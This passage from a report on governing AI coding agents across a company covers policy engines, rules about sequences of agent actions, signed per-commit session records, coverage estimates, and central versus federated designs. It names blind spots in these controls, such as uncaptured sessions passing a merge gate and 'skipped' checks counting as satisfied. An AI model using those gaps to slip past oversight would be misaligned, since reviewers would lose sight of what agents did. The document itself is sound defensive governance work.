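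Tallam built and measured the core of the policy engine. In every trial, the permission limits worked and decisions could be reconstructed from the evidence. Each decision took less than ten microseconds, so 50,000 tool calls a day would need less than half a second of computing. The decision itself is therefore unlikely to slow developers down, but collecting the facts for it could take much longer.

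The paper argues for the design's general guarantees but doesn't formally prove them, and it leaves testing the full system with live agents for later. The design would also be hard to fit to existing coding products, because its reasoning plane has to act at seven points, starting when an agent forms a plan. Codex's hooks run when someone submits a prompt and before many tool calls, but none runs when a plan is finished.

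#### Rules about sequences of actions

An agent may have permission to read a customer database and to send email. Doing both in one session could leak the database. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that ordinary access control misses this because it judges each action without regard to what came before. They define a policy as a function:

```text
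chance of a violation =
  policy(agent, actions so far, proposed action, state of the organisation)
```

Access control is a special case that ignores "actions so far". A fuller rule could allow a push to a public repository at the start of a session but block it after the agent has opened customer data.

One of the best arguments for a shared layer is that it could apply rules that depend on the actions of more than one tool. Suppose Claude Code copies customer records into a project folder, and an hour later Cursor sends the folder's contents to an outside server. Neither product's history contains both steps, so only a system that receives events from both and can link them to the same file could apply a rule against that sequence.

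Asking a person to approve every risky action wouldn't solve the problem either. If 1,000 sessions a day each produced two requests, and each request took a minute to review, the reviews would take about 33 hours a day. Kaptein and colleagues recommend using the history to decide when to ask, and showing the reviewer the steps that matter.

The paper discusses how to build the system but presents no implementation or experimental results. It also leaves open how to estimate the chance of a violation accurately. A rule that blocked every push after any sensitive read might prevent leaks but also stop much legitimate work.

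#### A signed record for each commit

Kainan and Hershman's Agentic Process Evidence checks the work when someone wants to merge or release it. A collector outside the agent's control saves each session's log. After the commit, the collector signs a statement that lists the sessions, the tools and models they used, the person responsible and the hash of each log. A gate on the code host then checks the signature, the commit and the hashes, and blocks the change if the statement is missing.

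On GitHub, the gate has to report a failure when a statement is missing, because a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied. The design also places the final record on the main branch, because developers often rewrite or combine commits before the commits reach that branch.

A complete set of records would have helped with Dana's leaked key, because the statement would have listed both the Codex and Claude Code sessions. But if the Codex collector had failed, a statement that listed only Claude Code could still have passed every check. The gate can detect a missing statement or a change to a listed log, but not a session that nobody captured. A company would also need a way to merge code that a person wrote without an agent.

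Another model could read the logs and judge whether the agent kept to its task and the company's guidelines. Kainan and Hershman would store that judgement separately, which is sensible because it may be wrong.

| Proposal | When it checks | What the paper tested | What remains a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam | Before and during actions | The core of the policy engine | The full system with live agents |
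| Kaptein and colleagues | Before each action, using earlier ones | Nothing | The whole system |
| Kainan and Hershman | Before a merge or release | Nothing | The whole system |

A company could adopt the signed record first, because it needs the least cooperation from vendors. It can collect logs through existing hooks and put the check on the code host. Rules about sequences across several products need live events from all of them, which is much harder.

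### How much of the fleet does the layer cover?

A session counts towards coverage only if the company knows about it, governs it by policy and records it. The following numbers are invented:

| Product | Sessions a day | Share covered | Covered sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 98% | 490 |
| B | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| C | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| D (unapproved) | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75% | 750 |

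The overall figure is 750 divided by 1,000, or 75%. A plain average of the four percentages would be 54.5%, because it weights every product equally regardless of its number of sessions.

Separate totals for known, governed and recorded sessions don't show a company what share of sessions meets all three conditions. If it knows about 95% of sessions, governs 90% and records 88%, that share could be anywhere from 73% to 88%, depending on how much the gaps overlap. To calculate it, the common layer has to check each session against all three conditions.

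#### Counting the sessions that left no record

The total number of sessions has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the tools' own reports. Suppose product B's export breaks and all 200 of its covered sessions disappear from the log store. A company that uses the store for its total would count 550 sessions, all of them covered, and report 100% coverage. With an independent total of 1,000, it would see coverage fall from 75% to 55%.

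On company laptops, the count can come from software that records when agent programs start. For cloud agents, a company can use the code host's record of jobs and connected apps. These sources need a common definition of a session, because one program can run several sessions and a developer can resume one session in a new program. They also miss agents running on personal computers.

The total is therefore an estimate, and the company should report it as one. If the true number is between 1,000 and 1,200, coverage is between 62.5% and 75%.

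The table can also help a company decide what to fix first. Raising product A's coverage from 98% to 100% would cover ten more sessions a day. Raising C to 80% would cover 60 more, and raising D to 80% would cover 80 more. But sessions differ in risk, and ten with production passwords may matter more than 80 that edit documentation, so companies should calculate coverage separately for agents with access to sensitive systems.

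### Objections to a common layer

#### Common rules could be weak rules

A shared policy limited to rules that every product can express exactly would leave out all three earlier examples, on secrets, pushes and MCP servers. This is a good reason to write the policy in terms of the results it should achieve. Each product can then receive the strictest version it supports, and the company can close the remaining gaps with outside controls or by limiting where the weaker product may run.

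#### Upkeep never ends

Suppose a company tests three rules in four products, each on three surfaces and by three routes. That makes 108 tests. At two minutes each, they take under four hours and can run overnight. Investigating failures takes longer. If 5% of the tests fail each week and each failure takes two hours to investigate, someone will spend about 11 hours a week on failures.

A company with thousands of developers can easily afford that. One with 20 developers might do better to approve fewer products and test only the rules that protect its most valuable data. Most of this work would be needed even without a common layer, because the products' behaviour changes anyway.

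#### One failure could stop everyone

This objection is strongest against a system that must approve every action as it happens. If the approval service works 99.9% of the time, developers lose nearly nine hours a year. Tallam's design has five planes. If an action needed all five, and each worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, developers would lose about 44 hours a year.

A compiler avoids most of this risk because each product keeps its last settings when the compiler is down. Where a live check is necessary, the company can decide which actions to allow when the service is unreachable. An agent might still be able to edit local files, for example, but not deploy code. The layer can still spread a bad rule to every product at once, so new rules should go to a small group of developers first.

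#### The store would be a target

A central archive of prompts and commands would be valuable to a thief, which is another reason to filter commands and keep full transcripts in a separate store. The transcripts can also be deleted sooner.

Signed records make it easier to delete logs early. In Kainan and Hershman's design, the signed statement remains after the company deletes a log for privacy reasons, so the company can still show which sessions contributed to a commit. But the format's optional fields for a summary and the developer's intentions could reproduce the private details the company meant to delete.

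The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, which datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes as a legal baseline, applies to high-risk systems. Companies shouldn't cite the Act to justify long storage of ordinary coding sessions. For those, they need their own reason to keep personal data and a retention period that fits it.

#### Records of agents are also records of people

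The audit layer would show when developers worked, what they asked and how often they made mistakes. Vendors already offer some of this. As of May, Codex's dashboard let managers rank users by measures such as number of turns and "current streak". OpenAI leaves out lines of code partly because they are a noisy measure of productivity, but the number of turns isn't obviously a better one.

In the EU, scoring staff with AI could also bring legal duties that the coding tool itself does not. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* describes worker management as a separate high-risk category. The European Commission's *Employment* classifies a law firm's AI system as high-risk if it assigns cases using scores based on billing hours and response times, but not a system that tracks parcels to find delivery errors, because any monitoring of workers is incidental.

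By that reasoning, the category would probably exclude a system that looks for leaked passwords, but would include one that ranked developers to decide promotions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give its detailed interpretation. Once the duties apply, an employer will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

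Companies can go further than the law requires by stating in writing that managers may not use the records for appraisals, hiding names until they are needed for an investigation, and logging every search. Developers who expect to be ranked have a reason to move to personal accounts, which would lower coverage.

### Central or federated?

In a central design, one team writes the rules, runs the tests and holds the records for the whole company. In a federated design, business units run their own layers under shared rules. Tallam instead uses "federated" for separate controls that each approve an action alone, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for several organisations that deploy agents in a shared environment.

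| Task | Central design | Federated design |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Consistent, but may not suit every unit | Suit local needs, but can drift apart |
| Investigations | One place to search | Units must share records in a common format |
| Private data | One large store | Smaller stores that can stay in their own countries |
| Outages | Can affect everyone | Usually affect one unit |
| Emergency suspension | One team can act at once | Depends on every unit responding |

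Most large companies will probably need a mixture of central and local control. The inventory, record format, conformance tests and emergency suspension work best centrally, because a gap in one unit can affect the others. Transcripts can stay with the unit that produced them, which would send only decisions and hashes to the centre. Local teams can write their own rules, provided those rules only tighten the company's policy. Copilot's team exceptions can loosen that policy, so the compiler would have to avoid using them for essential rules.

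Suppose a company buys a smaller firm that uses Cursor. In the first week, the parent company can add the firm's agents to the inventory and connect the firm's accounts to the suspension command. The firm can keep its own log store while the two teams agree on a format. If the firm forbids agents from pushing code, it can keep that rule, even if the parent company only requires approval for pushes.

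Contractors are harder to include. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation can control every agent from those in which it needs other organisations to cooperate. A contractor's agents are of the second kind if they run on the contractor's own computers and accounts. The company can revoke their access to its repository at once, but to obtain their transcripts it needs a contract that is in place before an incident.
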